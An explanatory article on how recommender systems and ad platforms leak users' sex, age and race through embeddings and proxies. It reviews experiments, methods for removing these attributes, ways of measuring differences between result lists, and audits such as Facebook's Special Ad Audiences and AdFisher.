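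The proof is valid, but its condition is hard to meet. If the total uncertainty is 1 bit and knowing a user's sex removes 0.1 bits, the proof applies only to recommenders that remove more than 0.9 bits, which is close to perfect prediction. Resheff and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs in "any meaningful recommendation system", but the proof doesn't establish whether ordinary recommenders leak, so the evidence for leakage in practice has to come from experiments.

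A second result in the paper does not require that condition. Once the item embeddings are fixed, a prediction depends only on the user's embedding, so it cannot contain more information about the user's sex than the embedding does. User embeddings should therefore leak at least as much of this information as the recommendations computed from them.

### User embeddings

Researchers test embeddings for leakage as they test other features, by training a second model, often called a probe or an attacker, to guess the protected attribute from them. Resheff and colleagues tested the embeddings of a standard recommender on the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M. Always guessing "male" would be right for 71.7 per cent of these users. The probe guessed gender correctly for 77.0 per cent when each embedding had 10 numbers and for 77.8 per cent when it had 50. It also placed 44.9 per cent of users in the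 correct one of seven age groups, compared with 34.7 per cent for always guessing the largest group.

The six-point gain over a constant guess is small partly because so many of the users are men. Melchiorre and colleagues trained their probe so that both sexes counted equally, and they reported balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error rate. On this measure a constant guess scores 50 per cent, which *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) also uses as the score for a system with no leakage. The probe scored 79 per cent on MovieLens-1M and 72 per cent on the listening records of 16,258 music fans. Age leaked as well, with scores of 47 per cent for seven age groups of film viewers, where chance is 14 per cent, and 58 per cent for four age groups of music listeners, where chance is 25 per cent.

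A platform that knows the sex of some users can also adapt matrix factorisation itself to infer the sex of the rest. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, model the rating that user i gives to film j as

rating = uᵢ · vⱼ + zⱼₜ + noise.

Here uᵢ · vⱼ is the dot product of the user and film embeddings, and zⱼₜ is an adjustment for film j that depends on the user's group t. The system learns the adjustments from users who have stated their sex. When a new user rates a film, the system checks whether the rating is closer to the one predicted for a woman or for a man. It gives more weight to films with a wide gap between the two adjustments, and discounts whatever the user's individual taste could explain.

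Recommenders often ask new users to rate a few items. Bhagat and colleagues showed that a platform could choose the items that reveal the most about sex or another private trait. With ten questions, their methods were 3 to 20 per cent more accurate at inferring the trait than the alternatives they tested, depending on the data, and the recommendations got no worse. A user would have no obvious way to tell such a questionnaire from an ordinary one.

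### Podcasts with sex left out

If a platform uses sex as an input, dropping it removes only part of the leakage. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, tested this at Spotify on a production-level neural network that imitates matrix factorisation and selects candidate podcasts for each listener. They trained it once with the listener's sex among its inputs and once without, then trained a simple linear probe on the embeddings of American listeners, half of them women and half men.

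When the model received sex as an input, the probe predicted it correctly for 99.3 per cent of test listeners. When the model received only listening behaviour and other features, the probe was still correct for about 82 or 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The probe therefore kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over chance.

The sample has no large male majority, so these figures are easier to interpret than raw accuracy on MovieLens. But Beattie and colleagues point out that podcast listening differs strongly by sex, and the leakage could be weaker where men's and women's tastes are more alike. Some of the leakage may also come from information listeners supplied besides their clicks.

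### Item embeddings

A podcast's embedding can carry information about the sex of its audience. During training, each click pulls the podcast's embedding towards the listener's. If most of the listeners are women, the podcast's embedding ends up closer to women's embeddings.

Beattie and colleagues applied the probe they had trained on listeners to podcasts. It classified 91 per cent of sports podcasts as "male", whether or not the recommender had used sex as an input. It classified 87 per cent of true crime podcasts, which have a mostly female audience, as "female" with that input and 89 per cent without it. They chose these two genres because their audiences were known to differ, so the figures don't describe podcasts in general.

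Across the whole catalogue, the probe labelled podcasts "male" more often as the share of men in their audience rose. With sex left out of the recommender, it gave that label to 75 per cent of podcasts whose listeners were about 70 per cent men, and to 90 per cent of those whose listeners were about 80 per cent men. It was also biased towards "female", the label it gave most podcasts with a nearly even audience, so the trend is better evidence of leakage than any one of these percentages.

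Item embeddings can also reveal an individual listener's sex. Beattie and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each person's top three podcasts and trained a model to predict the person's sex from that average. The model was right 83.2 per cent of the time when the recommender had used sex as an input and 82.9 per cent when it had not. Without that input, the share of women misclassified as men fell from 17.9 to 11.3 per cent, while the share of men misclassified as women rose from 15.7 to 23.7 per cent.

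### Recommendation lists

Outsiders rarely see a system's embeddings, but they may see its recommendations. Leakage through recommendations is also the most direct sign of user bias, because a program can guess a user's sex from a list of recommendations only if men and women tend to get different lists.

Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, tried to guess users' traits using only lists of 50 recommendations. They scored the guesses with macro-F1, which is calculated for each group separately and then averaged, so a program that always answers "male" gets no credit for women. On MovieLens-1M, that program scores 0.42. Their program scored 0.50, even though the recommender had no information about users' sex. Giving the recommender each user's sex raised the score by less than 0.01 and made the recommendations slightly worse.

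MovieLens-1M doesn't record race, and most of this research concerns sex and age. The closest evidence on ethnicity comes from Slokom and colleagues' test on music listeners, whose country was known. Guessing a listener's continent from their recommended artists scored 0.39, against 0.35 for always guessing the same one. Guessing whether a listener lived in the EU scored 0.50, against 0.34. Country is a poor stand-in for ethnicity, so these results show only that recommendations can reflect differences in taste between places.

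Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, inferred users' sex on MovieLens-1M with up to 76.4 per cent accuracy, 4.7 points better than always answering "male". Reaching that accuracy required much more information than the recommendation lists alone. Zhang and Liu tested analysts with different amounts of information, all of whom knew the traits of some other users. The table gives the best accuracy in each case.

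| Information available to the analyst | Sex | Age group |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 71.7% | 34.7% |
| Recommendation lists | 71.0% | 35.0% |
| Lists and the platform's item embeddings | 73.8% | 37.3% |
| Lists and text about the films | 73.9% | 41.2% |
| Lists, text and other users' viewing records | 76.4% | 46.5% |

Zhang and Liu's best program predicted sex less accurately from the lists alone than a constant guess would. But the lists seem to have contained some information about sex. The program's F1 score was 0.64, compared with 0.42 for a constant guess if, as seems likely, the score is an average over both sexes. The figure of 76.4 per cent applies to an analyst who has the viewing records of 90 per cent of the other users and knows the sex of 90 per cent of them. When both shares were 10 per cent, accuracy was still 75.2 per cent. Age leaked more clearly, with a gain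 of almost 12 points over the constant guess.

*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder, 2026) studied recommenders built on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (user 1, liked, *Alien*). These recommenders learn an embedding for every user, film and relation. In the model Hayder used, each relation is a rotation, so rotating a user's embedding by "liked" should bring it close to the embeddings of films the user likes. The system recommends the closest films.

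The attacker was a smaller model of the same type that was given only the recommended films. From lists of ten, it predicted the correct sex for 71 per cent of users, both on a set of Yahoo film ratings and on MovieLens-100K, a smaller counterpart of MovieLens-1M. Hayder compares this with 50 per cent for a random guess. But MovieLens-100K users are also mostly male. The score that Slokom and colleagues report for always guessing the same sex implies that about 72 per cent are men, so always guessing "male" would be about as accurate as the attacker.

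When Hayder replaced three of the ten MovieLens recommendations with random films, the attacker's accuracy at predicting users' sex fell from 71 to 65 per cent. It was 60 per cent with five random films, 57 per cent with seven, and 52 per cent with an entirely random list. Always answering "male" would have worked equally well with random lists, so the attacker was using information about sex in the recommendations themselves.

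### What happens when other systems reuse an embedding

Platforms often reuse embeddings, which are compact summaries of people's tastes, across several products. Beattie and colleagues warn that this can bring information about users' sex into a later model even if its developers deliberately left it out.

Suppose another team at a streaming company wants to predict who will buy concert tickets and uses the listener embeddings as its only input. Its model multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If men bought more tickets in the past, weights that fit the sales records will tend to give men higher scores. In the invented example with two numbers, weights of −1 and −1 give the average man a score of 0.6 and the average woman −0.6. The team may then advertise concerts mostly to men, even though its data doesn't record anyone's sex.

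The same can happen with item embeddings. A system could represent a new listener by averaging the embeddings of the first three podcasts they play, and Beattie and colleagues' experiment shows that such an average predicts the listener's sex quite well. Recommenders also often use embeddings to select candidates for a ranking model. If women and men get different candidates, their final lists will differ even if sex has no effect on how the model ranks items, because it can rank only the candidates it is given.

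How much this changes what people see is less certain. Beattie and colleagues measured what a probe could extract from the embeddings and left the effect on ranked lists for later work. A model that reuses an embedding may give little weight to the direction that separates the sexes if that direction doesn't help with its task.

Companies also share embeddings with outside firms, partly because a list of numbers looks anonymous. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested whether embeddings that language models produce from descriptions of films and books are in fact anonymous. They assumed the attacker knows which language model the platform used. The attacker runs public titles or descriptions through the same model and looks for the closest match to each leaked embedding.

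When the platform's text included titles and the attacker had a list of 1,000 candidate films, the right film was nearly always the closest match. Matching also often succeeded when the attacker had only descriptions from a different source. Beková and Alves then showed that someone who knows a few of a person's ratings can often find that person in the platform's rating data and recover the rest of their history. They did not try to infer sex or age, but an attacker who can identify the films in an anonymous viewing history has the kind of data from which Bhagat and colleagues inferred sex.

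## What removing the attribute and its proxies achieves

The simplest response to user bias is to leave the protected attribute out of the system's inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, report that the field widely rejects this approach because proxies remain. How much removing the attribute achieves depends on how well the remaining features predict it. In a simple case, one can calculate the effect exactly.

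### The arithmetic of leaving it out

Return to the invented city, where group A makes up 80 per cent of one neighbourhood and 17.5 per cent of the rest. Suppose members of A click on a certain job ad 4 per cent of the time and everyone else clicks 10 per cent of the time. A model that knows who belongs to A will predict these two rates, which are 6 points apart. A model that knows only where people live will predict the average rate for each area:

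inside the neighbourhood: 0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × 10 = 5.2 per cent

outside it: 0.175 × 4 + 0.825 × 10 = 8.95 per cent.

About 53 per cent of A lives inside, so the average prediction for A is 6.95 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the others live there, so their average is 8.74 per cent. The gap between the two averages has shrunk from 6 points to about 1.8.

The predictions are now wrong for many individuals. The 4,000 people in the neighbourhood who don't belong to A get a prediction of 5.2 per cent, although they click 10 per cent of the time. If the platform shows the ad only to people with a prediction above 6 per cent, none of them will see it. The 14,000 members of A who live elsewhere get a prediction of 8.95 per cent, more than twice their real rate.

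The share of the gap that survives is 1.786 / 6 = 0.298. The model predicts 10 − 6q, where q is A's share of the population where a person lives, so the gap between the groups is 6 times the difference in their average q. In general, then, the surviving share equals that difference. Members of A live, on average, in areas that are 50.8 per cent A, and other people in areas that are 21.1 per cent A, a difference of 0.298.

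To see where it comes from, write E(q²) for the average of q² over all residents. The average q is E(q²) / p among members of A and (p − E(q²)) / (1 − p) among everyone else. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(E(q²) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the variance of q across residents, here 0.0625. The denominator is the variance of membership, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The surviving share is therefore the fraction of the variance in membership that the neighbourhood explains.

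The same formula works with many features if q stands for A's share among people who have the same features. Each additional proxy can increase how much of the gap survives, and if the features identified A perfectly, leaving out the attribute would change nothing. In Logan and Stults's census figures, the Black share of the population is 32 percentage points higher in the typical Black metropolitan resident's neighbourhood than in the typical white resident's. If Black residents clicked at one rate and everyone else at another, a model that used only the neighbourhood would keep 32 per cent of the gap in click rates between Black and white residents.

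### Estimating with the attribute, then holding it constant

So far the neighbourhood has predicted clicks only because it predicts membership. Most proxies are also useful for other reasons. Suppose the jobs are in a warehouse next to the neighbourhood, and living there adds 3 percentage points to everyone's click rate. Members of A now click 7 per cent of the time if they live in the neighbourhood and 4 per cent if they live outside it, while other people click 13 and 10 per cent of the time. The average click rate is 8.2 per cent inside the neighbourhood and 8.95 per cent outside. A model without the attribute will therefore rank people who live beside the warehouse below people who live far from it, even though living nearby makes both groups more interested.

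Economists call this error omitted-variable bias. The true effect of living in the neighbourhood is +3, and the effect of belonging to A is −6. A's share is 62.5 percentage points higher inside the neighbourhood than outside, so a model without the attribute estimates the neighbourhood's effect as 3 − 6 × 0.625 = −0.75.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a two-step remedy. The analyst first estimates the model with the attribute included, which here recovers the effects of +3 and −6. The analyst then makes predictions with everyone's attribute set to the population average. Everyone in the city counts as 30 per cent A, so the prediction is 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 per cent outside the neighbourhood and 11.2 per cent inside. Two people in the same place get the same prediction whatever their group, and predictions still reflect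 that one place is closer to the warehouse.

Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from an American system that profiles unemployed workers. They report that the method can eliminate proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than banning disputed variables such as ZIP codes.

The remedy doesn't make the groups' averages equal. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article about risk scores in criminal justice, shows this with a model that predicts which of 100 hypothetical defendants will fail to appear in court. Half the defendants are Black and half are white, and 80 per cent of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with 30 per cent of the white defendants.

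| Treatment of race | Average risk, Black | Average risk, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Left out | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Estimated, then held constant | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A criminal record adds 70.7 points to a defendant's predicted risk when race is left out of the estimate, but 54.1 when race is included. The first figure is higher because the record also acts as a proxy for race. Even with race included, a 27-point gap remains between Black defendants and others, because a larger share of Black defendants have records. If biased policing produced some of those records, including race in the estimate would not remove that bias.

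Dropping every input correlated with a protected attribute would stop a model from using proxies for it, but might leave little to predict with. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* tested its proposals on New York City pretrial data and found that all commonly used inputs were highly correlated with race. It also cites a 1987 study in which leaving out factors correlated with race cut the accuracy of reoffending predictions by 5 to 12 percentage points.

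Pope and Sydnor's method requires data on the attribute for the people in the training sample, which many platforms lack. It also requires some people whose neighbourhood doesn't match their membership. In the invented city, the method can separate the effects of place and membership only because 4,000 non-members live inside the neighbourhood and 14,000 members live outside it. If segregation were complete, no amount of data could separate the two effects.

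### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A lawsuit gave researchers an unusual chance to test omitting attributes on a real platform. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as its customers, and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. They settled a year later, and Facebook built a modified version of the tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job ads.

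The modified tool could not use a person's age, sex, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or answer to the profile question "interested in". It could still use country, region, profession and field of study, and it looked for people with similar online behaviour.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists and compared the resulting audiences. To test for sex, they made lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men and showed each audience the same plain ad for Google's search engine. When the list was all women, women made up 96.1 per cent of the people the ad reached with the original tool and 91.2 per cent with the modified one. When the list was all men, the figures for men were over 99 and over 95 per cent. Removing sex and the other fields shrank the difference between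 the two lists' audiences by about a tenth at most.

That is much less than the 70 per cent reduction in the invented city. One likely reason is that online behaviour reveals sex far better than neighbourhood reveals membership of A. Another is that each tool selected only the most similar 1 per cent of Americans, and such a narrow selection magnifies what the remaining features reveal. If a platform in that city knew only people's neighbourhoods, 80 per cent of the 1,000 residents it picked as most likely to belong to A would be members, compared with 17.5 per cent of the 1,000 it picked as least likely. That is a difference of 62.5 percentage points, even though the gap in average predictions was only 30 per cent of its original size.

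For age, each list contained 10,000 voters from a single age range. The table shows what percentage of the people who received the ad were in that range.

| Age range of the list | Original tool | Modified tool |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| 25–34 | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| 45–54 | 49.7% | 32.6% |
| 55–64 | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% |

Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the two tools' results as extremely similar. That description fits the youngest groups, but for lists of people aged 35 to 54, the modified tool was about a third less likely to reach people in the right age range. Much of the lost share went to neighbouring ranges, so the average age of the audience changed by only about two years.

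Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers needed an indirect method. They used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, and built audiences from 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters. They also uploaded two larger lists, each with 900,000 voters of one race. Facebook's advertising page estimates how many people an ad can reach. The researchers could work out how much of a large list was in an audience from how far this estimate fell when they excluded that list.

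On the large lists, the modified tool was no less skewed than the original. Its audience based on Black voters contained 62 per cent of the Black list and 12 per cent of the white list, compared with 61 and 16 per cent for the original. Its audience based on white voters contained 36 per cent of the white list and 10 per cent of the Black list, compared with 42 and 17 per cent for the original. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the modified tool was slightly less skewed than the original.

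These results cover only the people in the voter lists. Most members of each audience were not in them, probably because they lived outside North Carolina, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the evidence on race suggestive, not conclusive. The figures for sex and age count who received the ad, so they also reflect the influence of Facebook's delivery system. With a list of equal numbers of men and women, about 70 per cent of the people who received the ad were male. The comparison between the tools is more reliable than either tool's figures alone because both used the same ad.

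To see what an employer might experience, the researchers generated millions of possible email addresses for Facebook staff and gave the list to the modified tool. About 11,000 of the addresses matched users. When the researchers ran a job ad to the resulting audience, 88 per cent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 per cent for an audience based on random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 per cent of the first audience and 15 per cent of the second. An employer who trusted the tool to avoid discrimination would have advertised mostly to people who resembled its existing staff.

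Sapiezynski and colleagues think the skew should be expected when a complex system has many other inputs. They do not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement.

The US government later objected to the tool itself. In a June 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to stop using it for housing ads by the end of that year. The Justice Department has since confirmed that Meta did so and developed a replacement, the Variance Reduction System, which works on ad delivery.

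### Removing the attribute from the model itself

A recommender that learns from behaviour may have no input for sex that its developers could drop or hold constant, because the information is spread across the user embeddings. Researchers have therefore tried to remove this information from the embeddings through training.

In adversarial training, a second model, the guesser, tries to predict the attribute from each embedding while the recommender learns to make that harder. *FedAU2* (2025), which applies the method to recommenders that keep data on users' own devices, gives the objective as

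recommendation loss − λ × guesser's loss.

A loss measures error. Training adjusts the recommender to make the whole expression small, which favors accurate recommendations and large errors by the guesser. It also adjusts the guesser to make the guesser's own loss small. The number λ determines how much recommendation accuracy can be lost in exchange for larger errors by the guesser.

The usual way to train both at once is with a gradient reversal layer. Suppose a woman's embedding is (0.3, 0.3), and the guesser gives both numbers a weight of 1.4, which yields a 70 per cent probability that she is a woman. Ordinary training would move the embedding to make the correct answer more likely, for example to (0.34, 0.34). The layer flips the sign of that correction, so the embedding moves to (0.26, 0.26) and the probability falls to 67 per cent. The guesser then adjusts to the new embeddings and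 the process repeats. The recommendation loss pulls the embedding back if the change makes it worse at predicting what she watches.

Instead of using a guesser, developers can add a penalty for differences between groups. A common penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, is the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings, computed after transforming the embeddings so that each average also reflects its group's spread and shape.

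Melchiorre and colleagues used both methods to build a module that users could switch on or off. They left the trained recommender unchanged and learned weights for each user, which multiply the numbers in that user's embedding. If a woman's similarity to a prototype associated with romantic films is 1.2 and the weight is 0.8, the recommender uses 0.96 instead. Sex and age have separate sets of weights, so a user could ask for recommendations that ignore age but not sex.

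The researchers then froze the weights and trained a new guesser on the adjusted embeddings. This is a stricter test than checking whether the original guesser fails, because embeddings trained to defeat one guesser can still reveal the attribute to another. The table shows the new guesser's balanced accuracy, with the change in recommendation quality in brackets.

| Data and attribute | Chance | Before removal | Adversarial | Penalty |
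|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, sex | 50% | 79% | 54% (−1%) | 54% (−1%) |
| Films, age group | 14% | 47% | 23% (−1%) | 23% (−5%) |
| Music, sex | 50% | 72% | 60% (0%) | 54% (−1%) |
| Music, age group | 25% | 58% | 39% (0%) | 30% (−17%) |

The new guesser beat chance in every case, so some of the information remained. But the penalty removed most of it, usually with little damage to the recommendations. The exception was age among music listeners, where the penalty removed the most information and also damaged the recommendations most.

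Weak or unstable removal can increase leakage. With a mild penalty, the guesser's accuracy for music listeners' age rose from 58 to 64 per cent, because the new weights gave the recommender another place to store information about age. A single adversarial guesser with a high λ also tended to fail and leave more information in the weights, so Melchiorre and colleagues used up to ten guessers at once.

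Before the attribute and its proxies were removed, one woman's top ten recommendations included the films *Ever After* and *Clueless*. Afterwards both were gone, and *Terminator 2* and *Alien* had entered the list. The new list matched her later choices better, but someone who prefers romantic comedies might want the old one back, which is the argument for letting users turn the removal on or off.

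### Attribute unlearning since 2025

Newer research often treats removal as "attribute unlearning", a term borrowed from methods for making a model forget particular training data. Deleting data doesn't help here because the attribute was never in the data. The *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) for one such method describes a strict version of the task, in which developers can act only after the recommender has finished training. The method balances two losses, one for recommendation quality and one for how easily a model can tell groups of users apart.

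*LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing several attributes at once. The method makes a copy of the user embeddings for each attribute and changes that copy to reduce an estimate of the mutual information between embedding and attribute. It limits how far each embedding may move in order to protect the recommendations, then combines the copies in a weighted average. To protect another attribute later, a platform needs only one more copy and new weights.

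The paper compares LEGO with three other methods on three recommenders. For MovieLens-1M, each table cell shows an attacker's balanced accuracy at inferring users' sex, followed by the hit rate, which reflects how often the top ten recommendations include a film the user chose.

| Method | NCF | LightGCN | MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76% / 8.2% | 71% / 9.1% | 72% / 9.2% |
| Random noise | 55% / 2.2% | 66% / 3.1% | 68% / 7.7% |
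| Aligning the groups | 51% / 8.5% | 49% / 5.9% | 48% / 8.0% |
| Adversarial training | 55% / 8.6% | 64% / 4.6% | 64% / 4.7% |
| LEGO | 47% / 8.1% | 51% / 8.7% | 53% / 9.0% |

LEGO brought the attacker close to chance on all three recommenders and kept most of the hits. A score of 47 per cent is no better than 50, because an attacker who is reliably wrong about a two-valued attribute can reverse the answers. Adversarial training worked well on one recommender, but on the other two it lost half the hits and still leaked the attribute. Melchiorre and colleagues' adversarial version lost at most about 1 per cent of performance, so the loss depends heavily on the recommender's design and on which parts of it the training may change.

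Removing several attributes is harder than removing one. Aligning men's and women's embeddings in NCF reduced the attacker's score for sex to 51 per cent. When Yu and colleagues used the same method to remove sex and then age, the combined score for the two attributes fell only from 72 to 61 per cent. They argue that removing one attribute after another can restore information about the earlier ones. LEGO reduced the combined score for sex and age to 56 per cent. When occupation was added as a third attribute, LEGO reduced the combined score from 51 to 42 per cent.

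Recommenders built on large language models have the same problem. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) tested such systems on MovieLens-1M with and without the user's sex in the prompt. Models built for accuracy treated men and women differently. CFP, an existing removal method, did poorly on both accuracy and fairness when the prompt left out the user's sex.

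*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) removes directions from the embedding instead of training against a guesser. In the earlier example with two numbers, men and women differed along the diagonal. Projection deletes each user's position on that diagonal and keeps the rest, which makes the two averages equal. It also deletes any taste that runs along the diagonal, so men and women who love romantic films both lose that part of their profiles.

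To limit this damage, the method adds a small trainable module, called an adapter, that restores information useful for recommending. On MovieLens-1M, the original model had leakage gaps of around 20 per cent for sex and age. After the projection, every gap for a single attribute was below 2 per cent, and the recommendations improved. Some of the improvement may come from the adapter's extra training rather than from the removal. The method suppresses what the paper calls "linearly recoverable" bias, so a guesser that finds more complicated patterns might still recover some of the attribute.

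All of these methods act on embeddings or on the model that uses them. A platform that removes sex from its user embeddings may still choose candidates by location or device at another stage, which could bring back part of the difference. To remove an attribute, a platform must also know it for at least some of its users. Melchiorre and colleagues could adjust a user's weights only because the user had stated their sex and age.

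### When location is also useful

A podcast service can probably do without a listener's neighbourhood, but a useful answer to a pharmacy search depends mostly on the user's location. In a city with 50 equally good pharmacies, a list of ten that ignores location has only a one in five chance of including the nearest. This mainly harms people who can't easily travel.

Removing location can even hurt the group it was meant to protect. In the warehouse example, a model without location or group membership predicts a click rate of 8.8 per cent for everyone, so people who live beside the warehouse, four fifths of whom belong to group A, get no priority for its job ads. Under Pope and Sydnor's method, which keeps location, the average prediction is 9.8 per cent for A and 8.4 per cent for everyone else, because members of A more often live near the jobs.

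A platform can also use location only to calculate the distance from a user to each pharmacy or job and rank by that distance, without letting the model learn what people in each neighbourhood tend to click. Residents of the segregated neighbourhood would then get the same rule as everyone else, that nearer places rank higher. Results could still be worse in an area with fewer pharmacies or worse jobs nearby, and no change to the inputs would fix that.

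Rounding location to the town is a cruder compromise. A search engine could still list pharmacies in the user's city, but it couldn't identify those within walking distance, and in the United States rounding would remove only about half of the information that location reveals about race. The right precision depends on the query. Two people on opposite sides of a city need different results when they search for a pharmacy, but not when they search for a job they could do from home.

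## Measuring user bias

To measure user bias, researchers ask whether groups of users receive different results and, separately, whether the results serve each group equally well. They ask both questions because different results are not always worse, as in the pharmacy search.

### Comparing two lists

Suppose two people enter the same query and receive these results:

first user: A, B, C, D, E

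second user: B, A, C, F, G.

The simplest comparison is overlap, usually measured with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number of distinct items across the two. Here that is 3 / 7 = 0.43. Lists with the same items score 1, and lists with no items in common score 0. The order of the items does not affect the score.

Edit distance counts the additions, deletions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. Here, that takes one swap (A and B), two deletions (D and E) and two additions (F and G), so the distance is 5.

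Kendall's tau measures only order. For all pairs of items that appear in both lists, it subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Both lists place A and B before C but order A and B differently, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Tau ranges from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for the same order. Because it ignores items that appear in only one list, two lists of ten that share just two items, in the same order, have a tau of 1.

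Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It imagines a reader who looks at the first result and, after each result, continues to the next with a fixed probability p. If s(k) is the share of the top k items that the two lists have in common, then

rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × [s(1) + p·s(2) + p²·s(3) + …].

This is the average overlap at the point where the reader stops. In the example, the top items differ, so s(1) is 0. The top two contain the same items in a different order, so s(2) is 1, and the next three values are 1, 0.75 and 0.6. With p at 0.8, the result is 0.61 if the overlap stays at 0.6 further down.

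If the second user had received A, C, B, F, G instead, the Jaccard index, the edit distance and tau would not change. Rank-biased overlap would rise to 0.73, because the lists would agree on the first result, which readers are most likely to see.

### Matched accounts and background noise

When a man's results overlap little with a woman's, the cause may be sex, but it may also be a difference in age, home town or search history. To isolate one trait, researchers running a controlled audit create accounts or browsers that are identical except for that trait. They then send the same queries from every account or browser at the same moment, since results can change from one hour to the next.

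Even identical accounts often receive different results, for instance because the platform is testing a new version of its ranking on some visitors. Auditors therefore also run pairs of identical accounts. If two identical accounts share 90 per cent of their results on average, and a "male" and a "female" account share 85 per cent, then only 5 of the 15 percentage points by which the male and female accounts differ could be due to sex.

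### Location and Google's results

*Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) used this design to test how a searcher's location changes Google's results. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that location changed the results more than any other single feature. They were interested in location partly because it can act as a proxy for race, income and political affiliation.

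A program loaded the mobile version of Google Search and gave it false GPS coordinates. The 59 locations were the centres of 22 American states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts in the county that includes Cleveland. The districts were about a mile apart on average. The 240 queries consisted of 33 local terms, such as "bank" and "KFC", 87 controversial topics, such as "gay marriage", and the names of 120 politicians.

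The program ran each query from all the locations at once, sent every request to the same Google data centre and deleted cookies afterwards. It waited 11 minutes between queries because searches from the previous ten minutes affected Google's results. To measure noise, it sent each query twice at the same time from every location. The researchers also sent queries from 50 computers around the country, all reporting the same coordinates. Of the results, 94 per cent were identical, so Google was relying mainly on the coordinates and not on the computers' internet addresses.

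For local queries, between 18 and 34 per cent of the results changed with location, and the differences grew with distance. Moving from county to state scale changed about two more results per page and reordered another four. Most of these changes were in ordinary results, and maps accounted for only 18 to 27 per cent. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise that Kliman-Silver and colleagues could not confidently attribute them to location.

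Local queries were also the noisiest. Two browsers that searched for "school" from the same spot at the same moment often received noticeably different pages. An audit without pairs of identical searches would have attributed these differences to location.

Some of the 15 voting districts received similar Google results. To find out why, the researchers compared the districts on 25 demographic features, including income, education and ethnic composition, but none explained the pattern. They concluded that Google did not appear to use demographic features when it adapted results to location.

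That conclusion doesn't rule out user bias. With only 15 districts in one county, a weak relation between ethnic composition and results would have been hard to detect. Location could still act as a proxy, even without demographic data. The study also measured how much pages differed, not whether some places got worse ones.

Google told CNBC that it personalises search results very little, and only based on the user's location or immediately preceding search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it’s using very limited personalization in search results*. If so, location would be the most likely source of lasting differences in the results that different groups see for the same queries.

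### AdFisher

An audit can also change a protected attribute directly if the platform lets users state it. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) did this in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* with AdFisher, a program that uses automated browsers to run experiments on Google's ads. Google's Ad Settings page let people view and edit what the company had inferred about them, including their sex. AdFisher opened fresh browsers, set half to "female" and half to "male", and had them visit 100 popular employment websites. It then recorded the ads Google placed on the *Times of India* website.

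The researchers' equipment could run only ten browsers at a time, so they ran 100 blocks of ten and compared browsers only within a block. This prevented changes in the ads over time from looking like an effect of the sex setting. They trained a classifier to guess a browser's sex setting from its ads, rather than deciding in advance which ads to look for. They used 900 browsers for training and the other 100 for testing.

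The classifier was right 93 per cent of the time. To check whether this could be luck, the researchers shuffled the "male" and "female" labels within each block a million times and counted how often the classifier did as well. If the setting had no effect, the labels would be arbitrary and shuffling them would make little difference. After correction for the number of experiments, the probability of doing this well by chance was below 0.00005.

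The two ads that most strongly indicated a male browser came from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The more common of the two appeared in 402 male browsers and 60 female ones.

Datta and colleagues ran the experiment in May 2014. When they repeated it in July, the classifier was right only 55 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The number of ads for the coaching service had fallen from 2,170 to 48. All 48 went to male browsers, but they were too few to establish a difference. The May result is still strong evidence that the setting affected the ads at that time, but it depends largely on a single advertiser.

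The researchers also couldn't tell who was responsible. The coaching service may have asked for a male audience, other advertisers may have outbid it to reach women, or Google's system may have learned that men clicked more often. Separating these causes requires experiments in which researchers buy the ads themselves.

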